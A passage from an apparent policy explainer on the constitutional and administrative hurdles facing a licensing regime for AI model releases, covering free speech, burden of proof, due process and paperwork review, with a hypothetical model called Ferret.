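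If courts treat approval as a license to speak, the regulator must have clear standards, decide promptly and allow judicial review. The government must also bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Clear standards and prompt decisions would improve any approval system, but putting the burden on the government contradicts the main idea of a benefit test, which puts it on the developer.

The government's best argument is that it is regulating what Ferret can do to a computer network, regardless of the ideas in its output. Courts are more lenient toward rules that don't depend on the content of speech, and Mark and Scher think a carefully written approval system could survive. A safety test fits this argument well, but a benefit test fits it less well because a judge could conclude that officials are ruling on the value of the ideas in a model's output. Limiting the benefit test to measurable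 effects, such as repaired flaws, would help, but nobody can be sure until the Supreme Court rules.

Congress could include a fallback in case of defeat. The developer would keep the burden of production, meaning it would still have to submit its measurements, but the government would have to prove in court that the release would leave some affected group worse off. If the evidence on clinics were evenly balanced, Ferret's release would go ahead. This rule would be much weaker, though a developer that refused to measure anything would still lose.

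Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, is easier to satisfy. The government normally has to offer a hearing before it takes away a license, but Mark and Scher note that courts have allowed it to act first in emergencies, such as when it seizes diseased food. Giving permissions an end date also helps. In 1972, the Supreme Court held that a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university didn't renew it. A developer with a one-year permission would likewise have a weaker claim to keep it than one with a permanent license.

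Paperwork may cause the longest delay. A federal agency usually needs approval before it can collect a new kind of information from companies. Getting it can take more than six months, and the agency might need approval again whenever it changed its tests. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the usual review and public-comment requirements. The exemption would let the regulator keep up with new models, but it would also take away one of the few chances clinics and their patients have to object to the rules.
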